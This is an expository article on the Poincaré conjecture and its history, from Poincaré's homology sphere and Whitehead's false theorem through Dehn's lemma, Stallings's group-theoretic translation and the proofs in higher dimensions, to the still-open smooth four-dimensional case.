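# The Poincaré conjecture and Thurston's geometrization program: what the proof says about special and general problems

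## The question Poincaré asked in 1904

In 1904, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether every finite three-dimensional space with no edge can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in the space can shrink to a point. This is a question in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing. The Poincaré conjecture, that the answer is yes, stayed open for almost a century, until Grigori Perelman posted a proof in 2002 and 2003. His argument also proved William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, a much broader statement about three-dimensional spaces. Both are now theorems, though mathematicians still call them conjectures out of habit.

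### Manifolds, and when two of them are the same

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold, because a person standing anywhere on it could mistake the surrounding ground for a plane, which is the picture that Kominers (2008), in *Perelman, Poincaré, and the Ricci Flow*, gives to general readers. The surface of a doughnut, called a torus, is another. In a three-dimensional manifold, or 3-manifold, the neighbourhood of each point looks like the inside of a room. A manifold is closed if it is finite in extent and has no edge. The sphere and the torus are closed. The plane is not, because it goes on for ever, and neither is a flat disc, because it has a rim. (All the closed manifolds here are also connected, meaning that they come in one piece.)

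To a topologist, two manifolds have the same shape when they are homeomorphic, meaning that their points can be matched one to one so that neighbouring points stay neighbours in both directions. The surface of a cube is homeomorphic to a sphere, and the surface of a coffee mug to a torus. Two objects can be homeomorphic even if neither can be moulded into the other. If a length of tubing is tied in a knot and its ends are joined, its surface is homeomorphic to an ordinary torus, although nobody could undo the knot without cutting the tube.

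We can show that two manifolds are the same by finding a matching between them, but to show that they differ we need an invariant, which is something we can compute from a manifold and which homeomorphic manifolds must share. The oldest invariant is the Euler characteristic. To compute it for a surface, divide the surface into polygons and work out V − E + F, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and so does any other division of a sphere. A torus gives 0, and a surface with g holes gives 2 − 2g, where g is called the genus. John Stillwell, in the introduction to his English translation of Poincaré's *Papers on Topology* (2009), credits August Möbius with discovering in 1863 that any two closed surfaces in ordinary space with the same genus are homeomorphic.

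### Loops and the fundamental group

No invariant as simple as a count of holes can tell all three-dimensional spaces apart, so Poincaré looked for a richer one in the behaviour of loops, which are paths that end where they began. On a sphere, any loop can slide and contract to a point. On a torus, a loop that passes through the hole cannot shrink to a point, and neither can one that runs around the hole.

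The fundamental group of the manifold turns this into algebra. Its elements are the loops that begin and end at a chosen point, and two loops count as equal if one can deform into the other without leaving the manifold. The product of two loops is the first followed by the second. Loops that shrink to a point play the part of the number 1, and the inverse of a loop is the same loop travelled backwards. The order of multiplication can matter, so ab (first a, then b) may differ from ba.

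Gluing the left side of a square to the right and the top to the bottom makes a torus. Khan (2022), in *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow*, compares this to the screen of the arcade game Asteroids, where a ship that flies off the right edge comes back on the left. The two pairs of glued sides become two loops, a and b. The border of the square follows a, then b, then a backwards, then b backwards, and this route can shrink to a point across the inside of the square. So aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = 1, or equivalently ab = ba. Every loop on the torus therefore reduces to some number of turns around a and some number around b, and the fundamental group of the torus consists of pairs of integers. A surface of genus g, where g is at least 2, has 2g such loops and one longer relation of the same type, and the order of multiplication matters.

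A space is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Its fundamental group is then trivial, meaning that it contains only the identity element. In two dimensions, simple connectedness is enough to recognise the sphere, because every other closed surface has a loop that cannot shrink to a point.

### The 3-sphere and the exact statement

The ordinary sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from a centre in three-dimensional space. The 3-sphere is the same thing one dimension up, the set of points (x, y, z, w) in four-dimensional space with

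x² + y² + z² + w² = 1.

The 3-sphere is three-dimensional because three of a point's four coordinates fix the fourth up to sign. One can picture it without a fourth dimension as two solid balls glued along their whole surfaces, just as two discs glued along their rims make an ordinary sphere. A traveller who reaches the surface of one ball passes into the other. Every loop in the 3-sphere can shrink to a point. This is because any loop, after a small nudge if necessary, misses at least one point of the 3-sphere. Removing that point leaves a space homeomorphic to ordinary infinite space, where any loop can contract.

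Other closed 3-manifolds are easy to make. Glue each face of a solid cube to the face opposite and the result is a three-dimensional torus, in which a straight line from one face to its partner is a loop that cannot shrink. The conjecture is that a stuck loop of some kind always turns up, except in one case:

*Every simply connected closed 3-manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere.*

The conjecture is hard to prove because its hypothesis gives so little information. A prover starts with an unknown manifold, perhaps described as thousands of glued tetrahedra, and knows only that every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. From this, the prover has to show that the manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere.

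### An error of 1900 and its correction

Poincaré came to the question through a mistake. In his founding paper of 1895, *Analysis Situs*, he had developed two tools, the fundamental group and homology. Homology treats a loop as trivial whenever the loop is the whole boundary of some piece of surface inside the manifold, whatever the shape of that piece. A loop that can shrink to a point sweeps out a disc, so it is trivial in homology too, but the converse is false. On a surface with two holes, for example, a loop around the waist between the holes bounds everything on its left, so it is trivial in homology even though it cannot shrink to a point. *Folklore, the Borromean rings, the icosahedron, and three dimensions* (2020) explains that, in algebraic terms, the first homology of a manifold is its fundamental group with all multiplication forced to commute.

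That makes homology much easier to calculate but also weaker. Poincaré knew by 1892 that the Betti numbers, which count the independent loops and surfaces that homology can detect, do not tell all 3-manifolds apart. By 1900, in the second of five supplements to *Analysis Situs*, he had improved the theory by adding another set of numbers, the torsion coefficients. He closed that supplement by announcing a theorem whose proof, he wrote, would need further developments. *Towards the Poincaré Conjecture and the Classification of 3-Manifolds* (Milnor, 2003) gives the theorem in modern wording, as the claim that a closed 3-manifold with the homology of the 3-sphere must be homeomorphic to it.

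This is false, and Poincaré himself found a counterexample, published in the fifth supplement in 1904. *The Poincaré Conjecture 99 Years Later* (Milnor, 2003) gives a later description of it, which is the easiest to visualise. A regular icosahedron, the solid with twenty triangular faces, can be placed inside a fixed sphere so that its twelve corners touch the sphere. Each possible placement is one point of a new space. Two numbers fix the position of one corner and a third fixes the direction to a neighbouring corner, so the new space has three dimensions. It is a closed 3-manifold.

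Turning an icosahedron slowly through 72 degrees about an axis through a corner returns it to its starting placement, so the motion traces a loop in the new space. If each corner has a number painted on it, the turn moves each of the five numbers around the top corner on by one place. A small change to the loop cannot alter this final arrangement, because arrangements of numbers can change only by a jump. A loop that stays at one point moves no numbers, so the 72-degree loop cannot shrink to a point, and the space is not the 3-sphere.

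An icosahedron has 60 rotations that carry it onto itself. The fundamental group of the space has twice as many elements, 120, because a full turn returns every point of the icosahedron to its starting place but traces a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point. It takes two full turns to trace a loop that can be shrunk.

The other half of the claim is that homology misses all of this, and Poincaré's own calculation shows it in a few lines. He built the space from two solid bodies with two handles each, glued along their surfaces, and read off a fundamental group with two basic loops and two relations. In modern notation these are

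a⁴ba⁻¹b = 1 and b⁻²a⁻¹ba⁻¹ = 1.

The order of the letters does not matter for homology, so the relations simplify to a³b² = 1 and a⁻²b⁻¹ = 1. The second gives b = a⁻², and substituting this into the first gives a⁻¹ = 1. Both a and b are therefore trivial, and the homology is that of the 3-sphere.

When the order of multiplication matters again, a and b do not vanish. Poincaré added one extra relation, (a⁻¹b)² = 1, which can only make the group smaller. The relations then simplify to a⁵ = 1, b³ = 1 and (a⁻¹b)² = 1. Rotations of the icosahedron satisfy all three if a is a fifth of a turn about a corner, b is a third of a turn about the centre of a face, and a⁻¹b is a half turn about the middle of an edge. Since a and b do not vanish in the smaller group, they cannot vanish in the original one.

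Homology had failed as a test for the 3-sphere in a case where the fundamental group succeeded. On the last page of the supplement, Poincaré asked whether the fundamental group always succeeds, or whether a manifold could have a trivial fundamental group and still not be the sphere. He did not say which answer he expected, remarking only that the question "would carry us too far away". His wording can confuse a modern reader because he used "simply connected" here to mean "homeomorphic to the sphere".

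Poincaré had some excuse for his earlier error. Stillwell's footnotes show that he confused loops that bound a surface with loops that shrink to a point in 1895, distinguished them correctly in the third supplement, and confused them again in the fourth.

### Distance, curvature and the geometry of surfaces

The proof of the conjecture depends on distance throughout, although the statement does not mention it. A metric is a rule that assigns lengths and angles at each point of a manifold. On a flat sheet with coordinates x and y, the length ds of a tiny step satisfies ds² = dx² + dy². On other surfaces the coefficients in this formula vary from place to place, and the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its tiny steps. A manifold can have infinitely many metrics. For example, the surfaces of a billiard ball, an egg and a dented football are the same manifold with different metrics.

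A metric determines curvature. On a surface, curvature affects the angles of triangles drawn with the straightest possible sides. If the surface is flat, the angles add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, which has positive curvature, they add up to more. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around it from each other, has three right angles. On a saddle-shaped surface, which has negative curvature, the angles add up to less than 180 degrees. In three dimensions, the curvature at a point can differ from one direction to another, so a single number is no longer enough to describe it.

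Surfaces have three geometries whose curvature is the same everywhere: the round geometry of the sphere (positive curvature), the flat geometry of the plane (zero) and hyperbolic geometry (negative). By the uniformization theorem, proved in the early twentieth century, every closed surface has a metric of one of these types. The metric is round if the surface has no holes, flat if it has one, and hyperbolic if it has more.

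Gluing the sides of polygons together shows why a torus can be flat while surfaces with more holes need hyperbolic geometry. Gluing the opposite sides of a square makes a torus. The square's four corners meet at one point, and their right angles add up to 360 degrees, so the surface is flat there as it is everywhere else. This torus is flat like the screen in the video game Asteroids, unlike the curved surface of a doughnut. A surface with two holes can be made from an octagon, whose eight corners all meet at one point. The corners of a regular flat octagon measure 135 degrees each, for a total of 1,080 degrees, three times the 360 required. In hyperbolic geometry, however, a polygon's angles get smaller as the polygon gets larger. At one particular size, each corner of the octagon measures 45 degrees, so the total is 360 and the surface closes up smoothly. Surfaces with more holes need polygons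 with more sides and sharper corners, which also exist in hyperbolic geometry.

By the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, the total curvature of a closed surface equals 2π times its Euler characteristic, whatever the metric. If a dent changes the curvature in one place, the curvature elsewhere must change to compensate. A torus has Euler characteristic zero, so it cannot have positive curvature everywhere.

For surfaces, this gives a second way to answer the two-dimensional version of Poincaré's question, which Khan presents as a corollary. A closed surface in which every loop shrinks to a point has a metric of constant curvature. The curvature must be positive, because closed surfaces with flat or hyperbolic metrics always contain loops that cannot shrink, and the only simply connected closed surface of constant positive curvature is the round sphere. This last step has a three-dimensional counterpart.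 Heinz Hopf classified the closed 3-manifolds of constant positive curvature in 1925, and the 3-sphere is the only simply connected one. Hopf's list also includes Poincaré's counterexample, which Milnor notes can be built by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a turn. Using three tenths of a turn instead produces a hyperbolic manifold. In 1925, however, nobody knew how to find a metric of constant curvature on an unknown simply connected 3-manifold.

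Mathematicians facing a hard general problem usually try a special case first, hoping the method will extend to the general one. Poincaré's question is a special case of Thurston's conjecture. It concerns only closed 3-manifolds in which every loop can be shrunk to a point, and the expected answer is a single familiar space, the 3-sphere, whereas Thurston's conjecture covers every closed 3-manifold. Direct work on the special case went on for most of a century without a proof, and the proof eventually came from a programme aimed at the general conjecture. *How to see the eight Thurston geometries* (2020) presents geometrization as the theorem Perelman proved and Poincaré's conjecture as a corollary. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether the special result needed the general one or only shared its method.

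## 1904 to 1982: failed proofs in three dimensions, successful proofs in the others

Poincaré left his question open, and according to Kominers, mathematicians made little direct progress on it until the late 1950s. Several well-known topologists thought they had a proof and then found a mistake in it. Much of their work met the same difficulty. Simple connectedness guarantees that every loop can shrink to a point, but the disc it sweeps out may cross itself. To cut a manifold into simpler pieces, a topologist needs an embedded disc, which never crosses itself, and so has to find a way to remove the crossings. In five or more dimensions there is enough room to do this, and mathematicians proved those versions of the conjecture first.

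### Whitehead's false theorem

In 1934, the British topologist Henry Whitehead published a supposed proof. It rested on a stronger claim than he needed, that every contractible open 3-manifold is homeomorphic to ordinary infinite space. An open manifold has no edge and, unlike a closed one, goes on for ever. It is contractible if it can shrink to a point within itself.

Poincaré's conjecture would follow easily from this claim. Removing one point from a simply connected closed 3-manifold leaves an open manifold, and a short calculation shows that it is contractible. If it is homeomorphic to ordinary space, then putting the missing point back at infinity gives the 3-sphere, just as adding such a point to a plane gives an ordinary sphere.

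Whitehead soon found a counterexample to his own theorem. *The Poincaré Conjecture 99 Years Later* describes it briefly. The construction starts with two unknotted solid rings in the 3-sphere. They are linked so that they cannot be pulled apart, but one passes through the other once in each direction, so the signed total is zero. The region outside an unknotted ring in the 3-sphere is itself a solid ring, so everything outside one of the rings forms a solid ring, T₁, which contains the other ring, T₀. Inside T₁, T₀ extends in both directions around the hole, and its two ends hook over each other on the far side.

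Some homeomorphism of the 3-sphere carries T₀ onto T₁. It carries T₁ onto a larger ring T₂, which contains T₁ in the same hooked way that T₁ contains T₀. Repeating the step forever gives rings T₃, T₄ and so on. The Whitehead manifold is the union of all the rings.

Every loop in this manifold can shrink to a point, because it lies in some ring of the sequence and shrinks inside the next one. A loop in T₀, for example, shrinks inside T₁ as long as it may pass through itself where T₀ hooks over itself. However, the manifold is not ordinary space, where any bounded region fits inside a large ball and loops outside the ball can shrink without entering it. In the Whitehead manifold, if we remove any closed, bounded region that contains T₀, some loop in the remainder cannot shrink there. So no ball in the manifold contains the core of T₀, even though that core can shrink to a point.

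The example does not refute Poincaré's conjecture. When we remove a point from a closed manifold, the part near the missing point is a ball without its centre, and small loops there can shrink without leaving it. The Whitehead manifold has no such end. Whitehead dropped this important information when he generalised the statement from closed manifolds to open ones, and his generalisation was false even though the special case was true.

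Topologists still use Whitehead's construction. In *Exotic ℝ⁴'s as unions of two thickened circles*, Eli (2026) compares certain four-dimensional spaces to the Whitehead manifold. Each of these spaces is homeomorphic to ordinary four-dimensional space, but no homeomorphism between the two is smooth in both directions.

### Dehn's lemma

The German mathematician Max Dehn had encountered the problem of crossing discs in 1910, in a lemma he stated while studying knots. Dehn's lemma concerns a loop that lies on the boundary surface of a 3-manifold and does not cross itself. According to the lemma, if the loop can shrink to a point inside the manifold, then it is the edge of an embedded disc.

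Dehn wanted the lemma in order to recognise an unknotted loop from its fundamental group. Suppose that removing a thin tube around a knot leaves a space whose fundamental group is the integers. Some curve on the surface of the tube, parallel to the knot, always bounds a surface outside the tube, so it is trivial in homology. Because the fundamental group is commutative here, it agrees with homology, and the curve shrinks to a point. By Dehn's lemma the curve bounds an embedded disc, which is possible only if the knot is an unknotted loop.

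Dehn tried to prove the lemma by cutting the disc along its crossings and rejoining the pieces. In 1929, Hellmuth Kneser found that this procedure failed for some patterns of crossings, and the lemma became a conjecture again. Christos Papakyriakopoulos, a Greek topologist working at Princeton, published a proof in 1957.

Papakyriakopoulos's idea was to remove the crossings in a different space and then return to the original one. Arnold Shapiro and Whitehead simplified the argument in 1958. They thickened the disc slightly, crossings included, to get a small 3-manifold around it, and then built a double cover of this manifold if one existed. A double cover is a connected space that lies over the original with two points above each point, just as the edge of a Möbius strip runs twice over its centre line. The disc lifts into the double cover because every loop in a disc can shrink to a point.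 At some of the crossings, the two sheets that met in the original manifold are separate in the cover, so the lifted disc has fewer crossings.

The proof then thickens the lifted disc and repeats the process. Each step removes crossings, so the process must stop, at a thickened disc with no double cover. The boundary surfaces of such a 3-manifold are all spheres, so the loop lies on a sphere, where it bounds an embedded disc.

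The last step is to bring this good disc back down, one level at a time. Each level is a double cover of the one below, so at most two sheets of the disc can overlap at any point. Dehn's cutting and rejoining does work for crossings this simple.

In the same paper, Papakyriakopoulos proved the sphere theorem, the analogue of Dehn's lemma for spheres. If an orientable 3-manifold (one in which no path swaps left and right, as a loop around a Möbius strip does) contains a sphere that crosses itself and cannot shrink to a point, then it also contains an embedded (non-self-crossing) sphere that cannot shrink to a point. Together, these theorems let topologists use algebra to find surfaces along which they could cut a manifold.

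Dehn's lemma does not settle Poincaré's conjecture, because it applies only to loops on the boundary of a manifold, and a closed manifold has no boundary. Drilling out a tube along the loop creates one, but the loop may no longer shrink to a point in what is left, since the disc it swept out while shrinking may have passed through the tube. In the 3-sphere, for example, every knotted loop shrinks to a point but does not bound an embedded disc.

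### Bing's partial results

The American topologist R. H. Bing avoided the crossings by assuming more. In 1958 he proved that a closed 3-manifold is the 3-sphere if every loop in it that does not cross itself lies inside some ball. A loop inside a ball can shrink to a point, so this hypothesis is at least as strong as simple connectedness. For open manifolds it is strictly stronger, because the core of T₀ in the Whitehead manifold can shrink to a point but lies in no ball. To prove Poincaré's conjecture, Bing would have had to show that the two hypotheses are equivalent for closed manifolds, and he could not.

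Bing also looked for possible counterexamples. In the early 1960s, Raymond Lickorish and Andrew Wallace showed that one can build every closed orientable 3-manifold from the 3-sphere by drilling out finitely many tubes, possibly knotted and linked, and gluing solid rings back in a different way. Bing asked whether doing this along a single knot could produce a simply connected manifold other than the 3-sphere. Peter Kronheimer and Tomasz Mrowka proved in 2004 that it could not, using methods unrelated to Perelman's. Their proof settled the question for manifolds that need only one knot, but it remained as hard as before for the many that need several.

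### Stallings and the translation into group theory

The American topologist and group theorist John Stallings opened his 1965 paper "How not to prove the Poincaré conjecture" by writing, "I have committed the sin of falsely proving Poincaré's Conjecture" (quoted in *How Not to Square the Circle*). The paper appeared in the proceedings of a topology seminar in Wisconsin. At the end, Stallings admitted that he had failed for some time to see an obvious error, and he attributed this to an underlying fear of being wrong. He published the attempt partly to warn others, but it also turned Poincaré's question into a question about groups.

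The translation starts by splitting a closed 3-manifold into two handlebodies, which are solid bodies with the same number g of handles. If we divide the manifold into tetrahedra and thicken their edges, the thickened edges form one handlebody and the rest of the manifold forms the other. The two meet along a closed surface of genus g. This division is called a Heegaard splitting, and Poincaré described his homology sphere using one with g = 2.

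The fundamental group of a handlebody is a free group, with g basic loops, one for each handle, and no relations between them. A loop on the dividing surface gives an element α of the free group on one side and an element β of the free group on the other. Klug (2022), in *Kernels of splitting homomorphisms*, calls the rule that sends each loop to its pair (α, β) the splitting homomorphism. He points out that every α and every β occurs, because we can move any loop in a handlebody away from its core and out to the surface. It is less clear that every *pair* occurs.

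Every pair occurs exactly when the manifold is simply connected. For one direction, suppose every pair occurs, and take any loop α in one handlebody. Some loop on the surface then gives the pair (α, 1). This loop deforms to α in the first handlebody and shrinks to a point in the other, so α shrinks to a point in the manifold. The same argument works for loops in the other handlebody. Every loop in the manifold is a product of loops of these two types, so it shrinks to a point too.

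*Equations in Products of Free Groups and 3-Manifold Groups II* (2026) gives a simple standard form of the rule for the 3-sphere. The surface has basic loops x₁, y₁, …, x_g, y_g. The rule sends xᵢ to (aᵢ, 1) and yᵢ to (1, bᵢ), where the a's and b's are the basic loops of the two handlebodies. When g = 2, the loop x₁⁻¹y₁⁻¹x₁y₁ becomes a₁⁻¹a₁ = 1 on the a side, because y₁ contributes nothing there, and b₁⁻¹b₁ = 1 on the b side, so it shrinks to a point in both handlebodies. On the surface, this loop goes around the waist between the two holes. It does not cross itself and cannot shrink to a point there.

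By Dehn's lemma, a loop like this bounds an embedded disc on each side. The two discs form a sphere, and cutting along it divides the manifold into two pieces with fewer handles each. If such a loop always existed, one could keep cutting until every piece had a splitting with one handle on each side. The only simply connected manifold with such a splitting is the 3-sphere, and joining 3-spheres along spheres gives another 3-sphere, so the original manifold would be a 3-sphere.

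*Characterizing closed curves on Riemann surfaces via homology groups of coverings* (2011) credits Stallings and William Jaco with proving that Poincaré's conjecture is equivalent to an algebraic statement. The statement is that, when g is at least 2, every homomorphism from the surface group that reaches every pair (α, β) sends to (1, 1) some loop that does not cross itself and cannot shrink to a point on the surface. In Stallings's own formulation, given in *Equations in Products of Free Groups and 3-Manifold Groups, I* (2026), the homomorphism must factor in a non-trivial way through a free product, a group made by combining two groups with no relations between them. For example, pinching the waist of a two-holed surface to a point gives a space whose fundamental group is a free product.

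An attempted proof along these lines fails at the requirement that the loop not cross itself. It is easy to show that some unshrinkable loop goes to (1, 1), which means that it shrinks on both sides. The pairs (a₁, 1) and (1, b₁) commute, but in the group of a surface with two or more holes, two loops commute only if both are multiples of a single loop. The homomorphism must therefore send different loops to the same pair. But this argument does not limit how often the unshrinkable loop crosses itself. Stallings had replaced the problem of removing crossings from a disc in an unknown manifold with that of removing them from a curve on a familiar surface, but nobody could solve the new problem.

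His translation remained useful after the proof failed. According to Klug, Jaco showed that the splitting homomorphism determines the whole manifold, and John Hempel used this to put the conjecture in a simpler form, which says that for each g there is only one homomorphism that reaches every pair, up to a relabelling of the groups. Hempel's version is now a theorem of pure group theory, but the algebra did not help to prove the Poincaré conjecture. Klug deduces the theorem from Perelman's geometric work. The translation does not require the manifold to be simply connected, and *Splitting homomorphisms and the Geometrization Conjecture* gives a condition on splitting homomorphisms that is equivalent to Thurston's general conjecture.

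### What the direct attacks left behind

Many other people translated the conjecture into different problems. Papakyriakopoulos reduced it to conjectures in group theory in 1963, and Elvira Strasser Rapaport proved one of these in 1964. Moran (1981) was still working on the subject in *On a conjecture of Papakyriakopoulos*. Włodzimierz Jakobsche showed that Poincaré's conjecture would follow from a conjecture by Bing and Karol Borsuk about spaces that look the same at every point. David Gillman and Dale Rolfsen found that it was equivalent to part of a conjecture by Christopher Zeeman about collapsing two-dimensional complexes. A reduction helps if the new problem is easier, but in each case at least one of the new problems turned out to be as hard as the conjecture itself, and sometimes harder.

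The earlier false proofs also made topologists suspicious. In *The Poincaré Conjecture 99 Years Later*, written three months after Perelman's first paper, Milnor calls some of the past errors subtle and hard to detect, and expects nobody to be convinced until experts have checked every detail. Even after Perelman's proof, people have kept looking for a direct one. In *A Short Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Dunwoody (2025) revives an argument that he posted on his home page in 2002 and abandoned when others found errors in it. A previous version of the new paper had a gap on its eighth page, which he says he has filled. Nobody has independently confirmed the proof so far.

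No direct attack proved the conjecture, but the attempts produced Dehn's lemma and the sphere theorem, which became basic tools for all 3-manifolds. Wolfgang Haken and Friedhelm Waldhausen applied these tools to the general problem, using them to cut up a large class of manifolds along embedded surfaces. Milnor names their papers as the basis for much of the later progress on hyperbolic geometry in three dimensions. The manifolds they could cut up have many loops that cannot shrink, and those loops lead to a useful surface. A simply connected manifold has no such loops, so the best tools of the period worked in almost every case except the one Poincaré had asked about.

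### Dimension five and above

We can ask Poincaré's question in any dimension n by replacing the 3-sphere with the n-sphere, which is defined in the same way in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Above dimension three, the hypothesis has to be stronger. For example, the pairs made of one point from each of two ordinary spheres form a closed four-dimensional manifold. Every loop in this manifold can shrink to a point, but it is not the 4-sphere, because it contains two-dimensional spheres that cannot shrink. In higher dimensions, therefore, the conjecture is about homotopy spheres, which are closed manifolds that are simply connected and have the homology of a sphere. In dimension three, every simply connected closed manifold has the homology of a sphere, so the conjecture does not need to require it.

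Stephen Smale announced a proof for dimensions five and above in 1960. According to MacTutor's *John Robert Stallings*, Stallings, then in Oxford on a fellowship, heard that Smale had succeeded and, without knowing how, set out to find his own proof. His proof was quite different from Smale's and worked in dimensions seven and above. Zeeman extended it to dimensions five and six. Andrew Wallace also found a proof, close to Smale's.

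Stallings showed that a homotopy sphere with one point removed is homeomorphic to Euclidean space, which Whitehead had wanted to prove in dimension three. Milnor describes the method as pushing all the difficulties towards a single point, so that it gives no control near that point.

Smale built the manifold from a ball by adding handles. In three dimensions, a handle can be a solid bar with both ends attached to the ball, like the handle of a mug, or a plug that fills a hole. If we attach a bar to a ball and then plug the hole it creates, we get a ball again, so the two handles cancel. Smale planned to rearrange the handles and cancel them in pairs until only the original ball and a final ball that closes up the manifold remained. Two balls glued along their boundaries make a sphere.

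A plug cancels a bar if the plug's rim runs along the bar exactly once, but homology gives only a signed count of the passes. If the rim runs along the bar forwards, then backwards, then forwards again, the signed count is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, even though the rim passes three times. To cancel the handles, Smale had to remove the extra forward and backward passes.

### The Whitney trick

The tool for this was a trick that Hassler Whitney had published in 1944. It is easiest to picture in a plane. Suppose a straight road runs from east to west, and a path crosses it going north, then bends round and crosses back going south. The road and the path enclose a region between the two crossings. If nothing else is in the way, we can push the path across this region until it lies entirely on one side of the road, which removes both crossings.

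The general version concerns two manifolds, P and Q, inside a larger space whose dimension is the sum of theirs, so they normally meet at separate points. The trick starts with two of these points that have opposite signs.

1. Draw a path in P from one crossing to the other, and a path back in Q. Together they form a loop.
2. If the surrounding space is simply connected, this loop can shrink to a point, so it is the rim of a disc.
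3. Adjust the disc so that it does not cross itself and does not meet P or Q except along its rim.
4. Push P across the disc and out the other side. The two crossings vanish.

The dimension matters most in step 3. In a space of N dimensions, an object of dimension a and an object of dimension b normally meet in a set of dimension a + b − N. If that number is negative, a slight nudge will separate them. For example, two lines in a plane usually meet in a point (1 + 1 − 2 = 0), but two lines in ordinary space usually miss each other (1 + 1 − 3 = −1). For a disc that meets itself, a and b are both 2, so the number is 4 − N. When N is 5 or more, this is negative, and a nudge removes every self-crossing. When N is 4, the disc crosses itself at isolated points that no nudge will remove. When N is 3, it crosses itself along curves. A similar calculation applies to keeping the disc away from P and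 Q, with extra care needed when P or Q has only two dimensions fewer than the space.

In Smale's proof, the crossings take place on the boundary of the partly built manifold, which has one dimension fewer than the manifold. For a homotopy sphere of dimension six or more, this boundary has at least the five dimensions that the trick needs. In dimension five the boundary has only four, and Milnor notes that this case is particularly difficult. The proof for this case has an additional step. It first shows that the five-dimensional manifold is the boundary of a contractible six-dimensional one, then cancels handles in the six-dimensional manifold.

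### Dimension four

The four-dimensional case took another twenty years. The natural approach is to connect a homotopy 4-sphere to the ordinary 4-sphere through a five-dimensional manifold and cancel that manifold's handles. The crossings then lie in a four-dimensional space, where Whitney's disc has isolated self-crossings. In the 1970s, Andrew Casson suggested repairing each self-crossing with another disc. Each new disc also has self-crossings that need further discs, so repeating the repair without end produces an infinite tower of discs, now called a Casson handle.

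In work published in 1982, the American topologist Michael Freedman proved that every Casson handle is homeomorphic to an ordinary thickened disc without its outer edge. The infinite tower can therefore replace the single disc that Whitney's trick requires. The proof relied on methods for shrinking complicated sets that Bing had developed in the 1950s while studying badly behaved three-dimensional spaces, so in this case the failure in dimension three did contribute to a proof in another dimension.

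Freedman's theorem classifies all closed simply connected four-dimensional manifolds up to homeomorphism, using an algebraic record of how surfaces in the manifold intersect and one further invariant with two possible values. For a homotopy 4-sphere, the record is empty and the further invariant is zero, so the manifold must be homeomorphic to the 4-sphere. The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was thus proved as one case of a classification, as the three-dimensional conjecture later was.

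### The smooth case in dimension four

A homeomorphism may have kinks and creases, but a diffeomorphism is a matching between two manifolds that is smooth in both directions, so calculus carries over from one to the other. The difference does not matter in dimension three, where homeomorphic smooth manifolds are also diffeomorphic, but it can matter in other dimensions. The 7-sphere, for example, has 28 different smooth versions, if we count mirror images separately. Freedman's homeomorphisms are far from smooth, so he did not prove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth homotopy 4-sphere is diffeomorphic to the ordinary 4-sphere.

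*From knots to four-manifolds* (2026) describes how unusual dimension four is. In every other dimension, topologists have reduced the counting of smooth spheres to a problem in algebra. In dimension four, nobody knows whether there is more than one smooth sphere, though ordinary four-dimensional space has uncountably many smooth versions.

Topologists have many possible counterexamples to the smooth conjecture but no good way to test them. *A Dunfield-Gong 4-Sphere is Standard* (2026) shows that one of these, which Nathan Dunfield and Sherry Gong had built from a knot with eighteen crossings, is the ordinary 4-sphere. The paper also explains that a counterexample is hard to confirm because many of the invariants that distinguish smooth structures on other four-dimensional manifolds are zero on every homotopy 4-sphere. A researcher can therefore rule out a candidate by finding a diffeomorphism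 to the ordinary 4-sphere, but has few ways to prove that no such diffeomorphism exists.

In July 2026, *A novel construction of homotopy 4-spheres and real projective 4-spaces* added new candidates by enlarging a well-known family that Sylvain Cappell and Julius Shaneson had introduced decades earlier. Their construction begins with a three-dimensional torus and a 3 × 3 integer matrix A such that A and A − I both have determinant 1, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix describes how to glue the two ends of a thickened torus together, and replacing the neighbourhood of one circle in the result gives a homotopy 4-sphere. *The Smooth 4-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, a self-published preprint from March 2026, claims a full proof using a curvature flow, but the July paper treats the problem as open.

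As of December 2026, the smooth four-dimensional conjecture has no accepted proof or counterexample. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) lists topology among their subjects. The headline results in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* are in other fields, such as theoretical computer science and number theory. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* mentions a four-dimensional result, but it is about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle needs to point in every direction. OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* they concern the Kakeya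 conjecture in all dimensions, the speed of algorithms and a problem from particle physics. None of these reports mentions the smooth four-dimensional conjecture, but independent mathematicians have yet to check many of the manuscripts, so a relevant result could still come to light.

### Why the other dimensions did not help with dimension three

By 1982, mathematicians had proved the topological conjecture in every dimension except the one Poincaré had asked about. Their methods did not work in three dimensions, and Smale's proof shows why. In a three-dimensional manifold, the handles meet on a surface, so N is 2. P and Q are curves on that surface, and the loop in step 1 of Whitney's trick runs along a piece of each. Even if the manifold is simply connected, the surface has holes, so the loop may go around one and bound no disc on the surface. The trick then fails at step 2, before self-crossings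 become an issue.

In Poincaré's homology sphere, for example, one of the two relations is a⁴ba⁻¹b = 1. Each letter records a point where one curve crosses another on the surface of the splitting. There are five crossings of type a, four positive and one negative, and two of type b, both positive, so the signed counts are 3 and 2. For the other relation, b⁻²a⁻¹ba⁻¹ = 1, they are −2 and −1. The determinant of these four numbers is 3 × (−1) − 2 × (−2) = 1, so the handles cancel algebraically. They do not cancel geometrically, since the manifold is not the 3-sphere, and here the obstruction is the fundamental group. A simply connected manifold has no such obstruction, but there is still no disc on the surface to push across, so the extra crossings remain, as they did for Stallings.

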